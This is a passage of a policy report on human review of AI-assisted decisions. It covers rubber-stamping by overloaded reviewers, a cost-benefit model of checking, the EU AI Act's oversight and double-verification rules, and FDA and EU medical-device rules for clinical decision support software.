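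A public benefits office has fewer ways to give reviewers enough time, because it can't refuse applicants and others control its budget. Rubber-stamping there may still result from thrift, but on the part of legislators who impose the verification duty without funding it, which leaves caseworkers with a duty they effectively can't meet.

Outsiders can find out about a review by asking. Cigna's own records contained the review times, and when the Amsterdam judges asked Uber what its team had done, the company had little to show. Penalties are also not always for a missing signature. American courts punish lawyers for citing invented cases, even if they signed the filing sincerely. The argument applies in full only where inspectors check only the signature, as they may in a Texas clinic.

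People also rubber-stamp when they have no unrealistic duty to verify. Police in Detroit arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that was plainly wrong. Green also cites a London trial in which officers judged matches correct at three times the true rate. No law made these officers verify thousands of matches a day. The knee study set no time limit, and clinicians still gave up correct diagnoses.

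A mandate's effect also depends on what would have happened without it. If no state had required a doctor, Cigna might have let the software deny the same claims with no signature at all, in which case the mandate only added signatures to a process that would have had no review. The outcome is worse in an office that used to check its 300 riskiest drafts properly, because real review disappears if a new mandate makes the caseworkers spread their time over all 1,000. Critics who blame the mandate usually have this second situation in mind, but as far as anyone can tell, their best-known examples belong to the first.

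Nobody seems to have tested whether giving some overloaded reviewers more time, with their duty unchanged, would lead them to start reading. The patent-examiner study comes closest, and its examiners gradually became more lenient but still refused some applications. The evidence supports the limited conclusion that an unrealistic mandate makes cursory review unavoidable unless someone adds staff or cuts volume, and makes signing without reading likely where anyone checking the work inspects only the signature. Rubber-stamping can also happen without such a mandate, and removing the mandate would not stop it in an organisation that saves money by not reviewing.

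### When a real check pays

A simple inequality shows when an organisation that cares only about money will look. A check costs c. It saves a penalty F only if the draft contains an error (probability p), the check catches it (d), and someone would otherwise have traced the missed error back to the office (π). Real checking therefore pays if

c < p × d × π × F

In the benefits office, p is 0.02 and d is 0.9. Suppose one missed error in ten comes to light and costs the office $5,000. A check is then worth 0.02 × 0.9 × 0.1 × $5,000, or $9. It takes six minutes of a caseworker's time, which costs $6 at $60 an hour, so the check is worth doing. If better software halves the error rate, the check is worth $4.50, which is less than it costs. The break-even point is about 13 wrong drafts in 1,000. A signature is worth its cost in either case, because it takes two seconds, or about three cents, and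 an auditor will almost certainly notice if it is missing.

Even when a full check is worthwhile, a shorter one may save the office more. On the favourable curve, where the early minutes catch the most errors, the office saves most by checking each draft for 3.5 minutes, which catches 74% of errors. At half the error rate, the best check lasts 1.7 minutes and catches 48%. But if every check begins with 90 seconds of opening files, no check is worthwhile at the lower error rate, and the office does best by signing drafts unread. The time it takes to open a file can therefore determine whether an office shortens its reviews or stops reviewing altogether.

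The inequality also leaves out what the organisation gains from a missed error. An insurer that wrongly refuses a $350 test keeps the $350 unless the patient objects, and Cigna had estimated for one procedure that only 5% of patients would appeal. If 2% of denials are wrong and a check catches 90% of those, checking each denial costs the insurer an average of about $6 in lost savings, on top of the doctor's time. The benefits office's wrongful terminations also save money, at least for whoever funds the office.

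A fine of $10,000 would restore the $9, but *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) shows why raising the penalty may fail when it comes from a contract. In the model, a firm that sells AI-assisted work promises to pay the client if the work fails, to prove that competent people stand behind it. If the client's loss is v and the chance of proving the failure is θ, the promised payment must be at least v/θ to make the client whole on average. The firm must also have the money, and a court must be willing to enforce a payment larger than the loss.

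Because the benefits office has a one-in-ten chance of tracing an error, the promised penalty would have to be ten times the loss. Bauer puts the highest enforceable multiple at one in the United States and about four in England, where judges upheld a default interest rate at four times the standard rate. A contract penalty could therefore be sufficient in England only if the client could prove at least a quarter of failures, and in the United States only if it could prove all of them. Failures are also harder to prove if the reviewer relies on the same underlying AI model as the software that produced the work, since both then tend to miss the same errors.

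The fixed point in the title refers to expectations that reinforce each other. Under English law, a court will enforce a promise to pay more than the loss only if it protects a legitimate interest. Bauer supposes that keeping capable human reviewers could be such an interest. But clients will pay for these reviewers only if the promises behind them are credible, which depends on what courts enforce. Two outcomes can sustain themselves. Either courts enforce large promises and firms maintain real oversight, or courts enforce only the loss, promises give clients no evidence of oversight, and judges see no oversight worth protecting. In the English version of the model, the market moves to the second outcome if people expect courts to enforce less than about 1.77 times the loss. A long withdrawal of insurance could also cause this shift, and restoring the insurance would not reverse it.

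Bauer knows of no court that has recognised such an interest, and chose the numbers to fit a few legal sources instead of estimating them. The model also leaves out regulators' fines, which can be enormous, as they were for Uber. It is still useful for the inequality. Contract law and people's ability to pay both limit F, and a caseworker on an ordinary salary could never pay a $50,000 penalty. The chance of tracing an error has more room to increase. Bauer expects the logging duties in the EU AI Act to make proof easier, though nobody has measured by how much.

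### Critics of the person in the loop

Some scholars think that rubber-stamping has deeper causes than a lack of time. Green collected 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human input. Green's first conclusion is that people cannot reliably do what any of these policies require. Rules against solely automated decisions invite rubber-stamping. Officials often use their discretion badly. For example, judges in several American jurisdictions detained more people by overriding recommendations to release defendants. The policies that require meaningful input do not define it, and the usual aids can backfire, since explanations sometimes make people trust wrong advice more.

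Green also concludes that oversight rules make bad algorithms look safe. Austria's employment service praised the precision of its algorithm for sorting job seekers and, when critics objected, called it only a "second opinion" that staff would review. Green proposes that agencies justify each algorithm in writing before they adopt it, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and then get public approval.

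Much of Green's evidence concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Nobody can look up the answer when the judge decides, and Green reasonably says that judging such a prediction is harder than making one. Checking is easier for an invented citation or a wrong household income, which a reviewer can compare with a source in minutes. Reviewers in the passenger data units could often settle a match in the same way. Green also cites an evaluation of a child welfare tool in Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the tool's errors. The case against human oversight is therefore strongest where reviewers have nothing to check against, which is also where more time would help least.

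Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025), in *Rethinking the Loop*, are more hopeful about oversight in public benefits. They argue that it improves results if agencies provide trained staff, money, and time to analyse and overturn AI decisions. Their argument is weaker than it sounds, because they cite Green for the claim that oversight improves results and admit that little research shows what good oversight looks like. Their conditions are still sensible, and many of the failures Green describes happened where some of them were missing. Green's alternative would not entirely prevent rubber-stamping either, because an agency can write its justification as mechanically as a caseworker signs a draft. However, one document per algorithm is much easier for outsiders to read than 1,000 approvals a day.

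Crootof and colleagues argue that lawmakers fall into the "MABA-MABA trap", named after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". A legislator who worries that an algorithm lacks judgment adds a human reviewer and expects to get the strengths of both. But combining them also creates new weaknesses. A caseworker who would judge a file well unaided may judge it badly after reading the algorithm's fluent draft. Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to regulate the whole arrangement, including the design of the software and the organisation around the reviewer, as the rules for railways and nuclear reactors do.

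A defender of blanket mandates could argue that human reviewers serve purposes other than accuracy. Crootof and colleagues list roles such as protecting dignity and slowing a process down, which a reviewer might fill without catching a single error. This argument works for a caseworker who reads the file and talks to the family. It fails for a reviewer who signs without reading, because that reviewer neither slows the process nor pays attention to anyone. The only role left for that reviewer is the one Crootof and colleagues call the "warm body".

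Such a person can still be useful to an organisation as someone to blame. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, described this in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that in an automated system, the nearest human absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the company behind it, even if that person had little control. Elish cites the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where official accounts stressed operator error although the control room had given the operators misleading information. After the Detroit arrest, the police chief likewise blamed "sloppy" investigative work and the department disciplined the detective, although by the chief's own account the software was wrong 96% of the time.

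Blame has not always fallen on the individual reviewer. In the foreclosure scandal, the largest payments came from the banks, and the best-known prison sentence went to Lorraine Brown, the president of DocX, a company that had produced forged mortgage documents in bulk. The lawsuits over PxDx name Cigna, and the Dutch fine went to Uber rather than the team in Kraków. The difference may lie in how the failure came to light. After a single accident, investigators start with the operator. Stephan's 10,000 documents a month and Cigna's 1.2 seconds were rates, which lead people to ask who set the workload. A caseworker who misses one wrongful termination can't point to the workload in their defence unless the office keeps and discloses a record of how many drafts it assigned that day.

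## The EU AI Act: oversight in proportion to risk, with one rule of double verification

An office with too few caseworkers to check every draft does not automatically break the EU AI Act. The Act requires providers to build high-risk software that people can understand, overrule and stop, and it requires deployers to assign suitable people to oversee it. It requires individual outputs to be checked only when a system identifies people at a distance by their faces or other bodily features.

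### How a system becomes high-risk

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) set out Article 6's two routes into the high-risk class. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that EU product law covers and that needs an outside assessment before sale, as many medical devices do. It is also high-risk if its intended use appears in Annex III, a list of eight areas that includes hiring, exam scoring, credit, policing and border control. The benefits office's software falls under Annex III, which covers systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or revoke benefits.

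The provider makes this classification itself, supervised by market surveillance authorities. Under the European Commission's draft, a provider that markets a general tool for every purpose cannot avoid the duties just by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service.

A system with a use on the Annex III list can still avoid the high-risk classification if it does not profile people and poses no significant risk, for instance because it does not materially influence decisions. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) quotes the four qualifying cases: performing a narrow procedural task, improving work that a person has already completed, detecting departures from earlier decision patterns, and performing a preparatory task. Freshfields, a law firm, cites converting unstructured data into structured data as an example of a procedural task. In the benefits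 office, a tool that sorts incoming letters by type could qualify.

A caseworker with 108 seconds to review a draft will usually send what the software wrote, so the draft materially influences the outcome, even though the software's provider might argue that it is only preparatory because a caseworker approves it. According to Bauer, the Commission's draft also keeps a system in the high-risk class if the person reviewing its output cannot in fact overturn it. Weaker human review therefore undermines the provider's case for an exemption.

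The provider decides whether its own product qualifies for this exemption, and saves money if it concludes that it does. It must document its reasoning before launch and register the system. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, reduced the information that the register requires.

### What the provider builds and the deployer staffs

Under Article 14, the provider must first design a high-risk system so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use, with measures that match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build these measures in, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For the benefits office, a built-in measure might be a screen that shows each income figure beside the payslip it came from, and a measure for the deployer might be an instruction that a senior caseworker approve every termination.

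Deployers must follow the provider's instructions for use, so a provider could create a blanket mandate by contract. Writing "a qualified person must verify every output" takes the provider almost no effort and shifts the work, and perhaps the blame, to the deployer. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, notes that how closely people followed the instructions will matter if the technology causes harm. A market surveillance authority could object that an instruction nobody can carry out does not make effective oversight possible, but it would need to know how much time deployers typically have for verification.

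Article 14(4) lists five things that the people assigned to oversight must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". Most of the five do not require anyone to open every draft.

| Ability in Article 14(4) | What it might mean in the benefits office | Grows with the number of drafts? |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor its operation | Know which claims it handles badly, and watch error rates | Only slightly |
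| Stay aware of automation bias | Training and reminders | No |
| Interpret the output correctly | See which facts and which rule a draft relies on | Only for drafts that someone reads |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular situation | Change or withdraw a draft | Only for drafts that someone reads |
| Intervene or stop the system safely | Halt the day's batch | No |

Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. The deployer must also monitor the system and suspend its use if it has reason to think that the system presents a serious risk. A caseworker who needs a manager's permission for every correction would hardly have the necessary authority. The article doesn't mention time, but a court could read "support" to include enough hours for the job. However,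 the article also preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources, and a deployer with five caseworkers would cite this against that reading.

### An ability that nobody has time to use

Suppose the office fully checks its 300 riskiest drafts and releases the other 700 unread. Caseworkers could have opened any of the 700 or stopped the whole batch. On a narrow reading of Article 14, that ability is enough. Bauer reads the article this way, as requiring that a person be able to override the system but not that a person be present. He adds that regulators will find this ability hard to verify, since they can observe only that the deployer assigned and trained someone.

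The word "effectively" supports a stricter reading. If a wrongful termination goes out at six in the evening and no caseworker had a spare minute all day, the caseworkers could override it only in theory. Even on this reading, the office would have to show that its caseworkers could reach the drafts most likely to do serious harm before the letters went out, but it would not have to check every draft. It could meet this requirement by reviewing the day's 120 terminations first, which at six minutes each would take 12 of its 30 hours.

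Courts have not had to choose between the readings because the duties do not apply yet. Even if the office complied with Article 14, the 700 unread drafts could still count as solely automated decisions under the GDPR, which the AI Act does not change.

### Two people for one match

Article 14(5) is the exception. It covers remote biometric identification, in which software compares people's faces, gait or other features with a database, typically from a distance and without their participation. A deployer may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. In this report's terms, this is a blanket mandate with at least two reviewers per item, but it covers only the matches the deployer wants to act on.

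According to the Act's preamble, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, the Act requires double verification because an incorrect match can have significant consequences for the person identified. These matches also suit individual checking for the same reasons as the passenger data matches.

The duty is still expensive. Take an operator with 500 matches a day and a five-minute check:

500 × 5 minutes × 2 reviewers = 5,000 minutes, or about 83 hours

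At six hours of reviewing per person, that takes 14 people, or seven if each match needed only one reviewer. With only the benefits office's five caseworkers, the operator could properly verify 180 matches a day. It would have to ignore the other 320 or raise the similarity score at which the software reports a match. Raising the score would also lose some genuine matches.

The benefit of adding a second seven people depends on whether they make the same mistakes as the first seven. Suppose 400 of the 500 matches are wrong, about the share that passenger data reviewers dropped in 2019, and each reviewer catches 90% of those. A single reviewer would confirm 40 wrong matches a day. If the second reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the first's, both would confirm only 4. The extra 42 hours would then prevent 36 false identifications, at roughly 70 minutes each, which seems worthwhile if the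 alternative is a wrongful arrest. But a lookalike who fools one person will often fool another, and if the two reviewers' errors overlapped completely, the extra hours would prevent none. A second check can also miss more suspects. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of the 100 genuine matches, two reviewers lose about 10 instead of 5.

An operator might instead add the second signature without adding staff, leaving each reviewer two and a half minutes. On the favourable curve, halving the time raises each reviewer's miss rate from 10% to 32%. If their errors are unrelated, both reviewers miss the same wrong match 10% of the time (0.32 × 0.32), the same rate as one reviewer with five minutes. The more their errors overlap, the more wrong matches get through, up to about 126 a day instead of 40 if the overlap is complete. Without extra staff time, a second reviewer helps mainly if the two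 would overlook different things however long they looked.

The Act does not say how long a verification must take or what "separately" requires. According to the preamble, the two people may come from the same organisation, and one of them may be the person operating the system. The preamble also suggests that automatic log entries can be sufficient evidence of the two verifications. The logs must identify the people involved but need not record how long each spent on a match. Double verification is valuable because the two judgments are separate, but this is also the hardest part to prove. Two names and four seconds of work could satisfy an inspector who reads only the log, even if the second reviewer had seen the first one's answer.

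The double-verification rule has two large gaps. Annex III leaves out systems that only confirm a person's claimed identity, such as a passport gate that compares a traveller with one photograph. More importantly, the rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. Police and border agencies are the most likely to search for faces in a crowd, and their mistakes can lead to detention, so legislators could exempt many of the cases where double verification makes the most sense.

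A government could defend such an exemption where a delay of minutes lets a dangerous suspect disappear. It is harder to defend for a search of last week's footage, where the police have time to find a second reviewer. For such later searches, Article 26 separately forbids police to take a decision with an adverse legal effect, such as an arrest, based solely on the match, but a hurried check by one officer might be enough to satisfy that rule.

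### Where the design is weak

Apart from Article 14(5), the Act contains no number that anyone could compare with a staffing plan. An office with a coverage ratio of 0.15, or even 0.01, breaks no threshold. The EU's platform work directive, by contrast, expressly requires sufficient staff for oversight. The AI Act could have required deployers to calculate their own ratio and keep it on file, so that inspectors could at least question it. A fixed ratio would make little sense, since the same figure would have to suit both a credit score and a surgical robot.

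The duty on automation bias is just as modest. The system must allow overseers "to remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on it, and a provider could plausibly satisfy this with a warning and a training module. The clinicians in the knee study had received that sort of warning and still abandoned correct diagnoses. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that users trust accurate systems and so detect fewer of their failures, which makes supervision harder as AI improves. The essay overstates its case in saying that Article 14 does not acknowledge such problems, since Article 14 names automation bias, but it is fair to complain that Article 14 does not seriously address them.

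Legislators could have required that overseers' automation bias be measured, although they could not sensibly have required that overseers have none, because no provider can guarantee how a caseworker thinks. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* argues for measurement, citing an experiment in which people failed to learn to disregard poor recommendations even after an explanation and several rounds of practice. It also gives examples of successful oversight, including British child welfare experts who corrected wrong advice from an algorithm. This mixed record is a good reason to test each oversight arrangement. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of possible tests, from simple checklists to resource-intensive trials of whether oversight works. The benefits office could already pass a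 checklist, but it might do poorly if errors were deliberately planted over a few weeks for its caseworkers to catch.

The risk tiers are also coarse, because they apply to uses rather than to individual decisions. The office's software is high-risk both when it ends a family's only income and when it renews an unchanged claim. Article 14(3) allows the provider and the office to treat the two decisions differently, since oversight measures must fit the risk, but no provision requires them to.

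Outside the listed uses, the problem is too little oversight. Annex III covers AI that helps judges research the law, but not the same tool when a barrister uses it, even though it may produce an invented precedent. Article 14 therefore does not cover the AI use behind most of the fabricated citations in Charlotin's database. A court's duty to verify each citation applies whatever the software's category, which is an advantage of blanket mandates over a tiered scheme that depends on a list.

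### Recruiters and lenders who overruled the machine

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, has tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI. Some received recommendations from a generic system that discriminated, and others from a system designed to be fair. The researchers then held interviews and workshops with participants and experts.

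Participants were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one. In an earlier summary of the experiment, Gaudeul and colleagues reported that participants followed the advice in 55% of cases, regardless of its bias. Human oversight did not prevent discrimination by the generic system. The fair system reduced gender bias but not nationality bias.

These professionals disregarded the advice 45% of the time, which would look like vigorous oversight in a log, but they did not override discriminatory advice more often than other advice. The result adds to the case against judging reviewers by how often they disagree with the machine. It is weak evidence on whether more time would have helped, because discrimination is a pattern across many decisions and seldom shows in a single file.

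The experiment is therefore evidence for relying on Article 14's duty to monitor the system rather than its power to override single outputs. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) draws a similar lesson, calling in its subtitle for fairness measures that go beyond "human" checks. The Act already requires providers to examine their data for bias, and Article 14(2) presents oversight as a way to deal with risks that remain after the other requirements have been applied. This is the best reply to critics who treat the failure of human reviewers as the failure of the whole Act, and specialists quoted by IAPP likewise say that oversight is not meant as a catch-all. But the strength of this reply depends on how well the other requirements work, and in the experiment even the system designed to be fair did not remove the bias by nationality.

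### Too vague, or too demanding

Enqvist's questions about the draft Act (what people oversee, when, and who does it) are a useful test of the final text. It answers the last one fairly well by requiring overseers to have competence, training and authority. Oversight must cover the whole period in which the system is in use, but this could mean approving each letter before it goes out or looking at last month's figures. What people oversee could be anything from one output to the entire system. Baum and Laux's strict definition of an overseer, as a person systematically prepared and positioned to intervene, shows a similar gap. The Act covers preparation at length but leaves the overseer's position, including how many drafts arrive each hour, largely to the provider and deployer.

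Defenders can answer that a law covering exam scoring, credit and surgical robots has to be general, and that standards can supply the detail. They can also question whether effectiveness should mean only error detection. *Better together*, a legal article on oversight and fairness in the Act, includes accountability and empathy in fairness, along with non-discrimination. A caseworker who explains a refusal to a claimant may provide accountability and empathy without changing the result. But this defence depends on a caseworker dealing with the claimant, which Article 14 does not require.

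Other critics think the Act demands too much. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls its demands on high-risk systems excessive and the 2026 amendments "more cosmetic than real". That description of the amendments is accurate at least for the oversight duties, since the amending regulation did not change the wording of Article 14 or Article 26.

### What applies in December 2026

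It did postpone both articles. The high-risk duties will apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and to AI in products under Annex I from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. The European Parliament and Council said the main reasons were delays in producing standards and setting up national authorities.

Software already on the market when the requirements for it take effect is exempt until its design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. If the benefits office buys its software in 2027 and the provider doesn't significantly change the design, the office's claimants might go more than three years without the protection of Article 14.

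Some of the other amendments affect oversight indirectly. The general duty of AI literacy now requires organisations only to support their staff's learning, not to guarantee a particular level of literacy. People who oversee high-risk systems must still be competent and trained. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing product law protects people at least as well as the Act does. For those products it can limit several of the Act's requirements, including Article 14. The Act no longer applies directly to machinery, and the Commission must write corresponding requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028.

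In May 2026 the Commission published draft guidelines that cover only which systems are high-risk. *EU AI Regulation Decoded's Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026) gives the end of the year as the target for the final version, which will not bind courts. Separate guidelines will cover the requirements for high-risk systems, and the amending regulation requires them to cover Article 26 as well. Meanwhile, Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has issued its own *Human oversight guideline* (2025), which it plans to update as European standards develop.

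The standard on oversight is further along than the guidelines. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German standards body's edition of the European draft, was open for public comment until 7 October. The draft has clauses on reaction time, overload and testing for automation bias, which Article 14 covers in little detail. For biometric identification, it also has clauses on technical measures to prevent the use of unreviewed matches and on keeping reviewers independent of each other. If the final requirements are strict, an operator may find it much harder to present two cursory approvals as double verification.

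If a provider follows a harmonised standard, its system is presumed to comply with the Act, but only once the EU has published the standard in its Official Journal. By 21 October 2026, only the standard on quality management had been published there, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its researchers keep up to date. The presumption covers the requirements for the system, not the deployer's duties under Article 26. A provider could therefore have a fully compliant product with a well-designed override button, while the benefits office, and eventually a judge, would still have to decide how many caseworkers should be available to use it.

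## Medical device rules: when the clinician cannot check, the product must be proved

Neither the AI Act nor American medical device law specifies how much time an overseer needs. But the American law has a rule for decisions so urgent that a doctor has no time to check the software's advice. In those cases, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the software itself rather than relying on the doctor as the main safeguard.

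### Software that a doctor can check

Hospitals use many programs that suggest diagnoses or treatments, known as clinical decision support. In 2016 Congress exempted some of them from device regulation through section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A program escapes only if it meets all four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns such as a heart trace.
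2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's record or a treatment guideline.
3. It supports a health care professional with recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. Its purpose includes letting the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that the professional does not rely primarily on it.

FDA's nonbinding guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (current version dated 29 January 2026) explains how the agency applies the criteria. Software for "a critical, time-sensitive task or decision" fails the fourth criterion because the professional is "unlikely to have sufficient time to independently review the basis" of the recommendation. The agency adds that automation bias gets worse in urgent situations because the user cannot properly consider other information.

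Before 2026, the FDA dealt with urgent decisions under the third criterion, out of concern that software might replace a doctor's judgment instead of informing it. The new guidance moved them to the fourth criterion. According to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the overall approach to such software remains the same. That is probably right about which products the agency regulates, but the move gives a better reason for regulating them. The FDA also moved its discussion of automation bias to the fourth criterion, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) notes. The first version of the guidance, from 6 January, still mentioned urgent decisions under the third criterion. The National Law Review suggested that this was an oversight, and the FDA deleted the reference on 29 January.

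Although the revision was meant to loosen the rules, the FDA kept the time limit and did not assume that a hurried doctor would catch the software's mistakes. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, quote the FDA's commissioner as wanting to "cut unnecessary regulation" and note that the agency, unusually, sought no public comment.

A blanket mandate keeps the burden on the doctor even when time is short. Texas, for example, requires doctors to review all AI-created records, whether they have ten minutes or ten seconds. Under the FDA's rule, a lack of time shifts the burden to the manufacturer, who has to show that the product is acceptably safe. The doctor can still overrule the product, but the case for allowing it on the market no longer depends on the doctor doing so.

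### A heart attack next year or tonight

One program in the guidance predicts a patient's risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. The FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements against it. The third criterion requires a set of options and the program gives a single answer, but the agency overlooks this where only one answer makes clinical sense. A second program does the same for the next 24 hours, and the FDA regulates it as a device.

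The two programs could use the same data and almost the same formula. A doctor told of a raised long-term risk can look up the evidence before the next appointment, but one told that a heart attack may be hours away has to act right away. The guidance similarly distinguishes software for chronic low back pain from software for back pain after an injury, which may need immediate treatment.

A doctor also needs something to check the recommendation against. Another program in the guidance ranks approved chemotherapy drugs by the results of past studies. It is not regulated as a device because it identifies the full study reports and shows which studies best match the patient. A similar program that ranks depression treatments is a device because it does neither. The guidance assumes in both cases that the doctor has enough time. More time would not help the doctor using the depression program,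 or a reviewer in a passenger data unit who saw only a score.

The weak point is that the FDA looks at what the manufacturer intends and says. In the chemotherapy example, the doctor "is expected to have sufficient time and training" to assess the studies. Reading five trial reports properly could take a morning, which few oncologists can spare for each patient. A manufacturer can therefore avoid device regulation by supplying links that hardly anyone opens. The agency says developers may sometimes need usability testing, but showing that doctors can find the studies does not show that they read them on a busy day.

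The rule also leaves out the most common reason for hurry, the number of decisions a doctor has to make, and addresses only how urgent each one is. If the benefits office's drafts were medical recommendations, none would be urgent, so the software could meet the fourth criterion even though no reviewer had time for a full check. Covington notes that the FDA still hasn't said when a decision counts as time-critical, and according to the National Law Review, the term could cover many health care settings.

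If the definition were broadened to include heavy workloads, the same program might be exempt in a well-staffed clinic but count as a device in an overworked one, and its manufacturer could not know in advance which would apply. Limits on a reviewer's workload, such as the American limit on how many slides a cytology technologist may examine in a day, address hurry caused by heavy workloads more directly.

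### Warnings come last

A program that counts as a device does not necessarily need a clinical trial. The United States sorts devices into three classes. Class I devices, such as tongue depressors, need only meet general rules. Class II devices must also meet special controls, which can include performance tests. Class III devices, such as pacemakers, usually need FDA approval based on clinical evidence. Manufacturers bring most AI devices to the American market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to a product already on sale, often without a new trial of their effect on patients. The proof required can therefore be much weaker than for a new drug.

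The EU Medical Device Regulation sorts devices into four classes. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa. It moves up to IIb if a wrong decision could seriously harm the patient's health or lead to surgery, and to III if the result could be death or irreversible harm. From class IIa upwards, an independent certifier called a notified body assesses the manufacturer's evidence. The EU has no general exemption for recommendations that a doctor can check, so the chemotherapy program that the FDA does not regulate would probably need this assessment there.

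The EU regulation sets the order of steps a manufacturer must take once it has identified a risk. ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, sets the same order. The table applies it to an overdose from a drug pump and to a wrong income figure in the benefits office.

| Priority | Drug pump | Benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Safe design | A motor that cannot deliver a dangerous dose | Software copies the income figure straight from the payslip record |
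| 2. Protective measures | An alarm when the dose exceeds a limit | Software blocks any draft whose figure differs from the record |
| 3. Information and training for users | A warning to double-check the dose | An instruction to check every draft |

A motor that cannot run too fast protects the patient on every shift, while a warning works only if a nurse has read it, remembers it and has time to act. An instruction to stay vigilant is therefore a last resort. Under the 2012 European edition of ISO 14971, manufacturers were not to claim any risk reduction from the information they gave users. The current rules let them count it, but only for risks that remain after the first two steps.

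A blanket mandate with no other safeguard starts at the bottom of this order. Suppose that 8 of the benefits office's 20 daily errors are income figures that disagree with the payslip record, and the software starts blocking those drafts. On the favourable curve, caseworkers with 1.8 minutes per draft catch half of the other 12 errors, so they miss 6 a day instead of 10. Getting down to 6 through checking alone would take 3.1 minutes per draft, which means nearly four more caseworkers.

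This order is a rule of thumb and does not measure how well a particular control works. A trained nurse who double-checks a dose can be more reliable than an alarm that sounds all day. A provider can also build a check into the software, so that it blocks every termination until a caseworker enters the income figure from the payslip. This is closer to a protective measure than to a warning, because the caseworker has to open the record. But software can only block errors that somebody foresaw. If a family's unusual circumstances are missing from the file, a caseworker who talks to the family is much more likely to notice them.

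### Two European laws for one device

Article 9 of the AI Act sets the same order for providers of high-risk systems, with design first, then other controls, then information and training for deployers. Manufacturers of many AI devices will have to comply with both laws from August 2028. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* describes this as settled since a political agreement in May 2026.

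Team-NB's *Artificial intelligence*, a statement from the association of notified bodies, says that a single procedure will assess AI medical devices under both the medical device rules and the AI Act. It also warns that certifiers who already assess medical devices may need a new designation under the AI Act, which could leave manufacturers waiting for a qualified certifier.

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would have moved medical devices to a part of the Act's annex where only a few articles apply, not including Article 14 on human oversight. The law firm Gleiss Lutz explains that the Commission would instead have had to take the Act's requirements into account when writing detailed device rules. Parliament and the Council rejected the move.

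The compromise gave the Commission the power to limit requirements that existing product law already covers. The European Parliament and Council confined this power to Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, so a manufacturer might no longer have to meet Article 14's design duties separately, but a hospital will keep its staffing duties under Article 26. If the Commission uses the power broadly, hospitals could have to oversee devices whose makers no longer have a separate duty under the Act to make oversight possible.

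The *AI Digital Health Newsletter* from MedTech Europe, the industry's trade association, argues that device law is already rigorous and that the AI Act adds paperwork without raising standards. Medical Device Network quotes an expert, Gilbert, who considers Article 14's requirements "completely needed" for medical devices. Gilbert has the better case on human oversight, because device law requires manufacturers to reduce errors in use and consider their users' training but does not mention automation bias or require that users be able to override an output. The industry's argument is stronger on risk management, where the two laws' requirements are nearly the same.

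The question may soon reopen, because the EU's legislators are still considering a general reform of the device regulations. In September 2026, *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026), from TÜV-Verband, the association of German testing organisations, warned that the reform could still take medical devices out of the AI Act. Parliament was due to vote on the reform in December, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026).

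### An eye test that no specialist reads

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first device to give a screening result without a clinician interpreting the image. It looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another test in 12 months. Because the software analyses images, it fails the first of the four criteria and would be a device even if a specialist had ample time to check its results.

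Michael Abràmoff, who founded the company, and colleagues tested the system on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. The staff who took the photographs had no experience of photographing eyes and received four hours of training. A separate reading centre graded more detailed images of the same eyes without seeing the software's output. Of the 819 patients whose results the researchers could fully analyse, 198 had more than mild retinopathy, and the software found 173 of them (87.4%). It correctly cleared 556 of the 621 others (89.5%). Both figures exceeded targets the researchers had set in advance.

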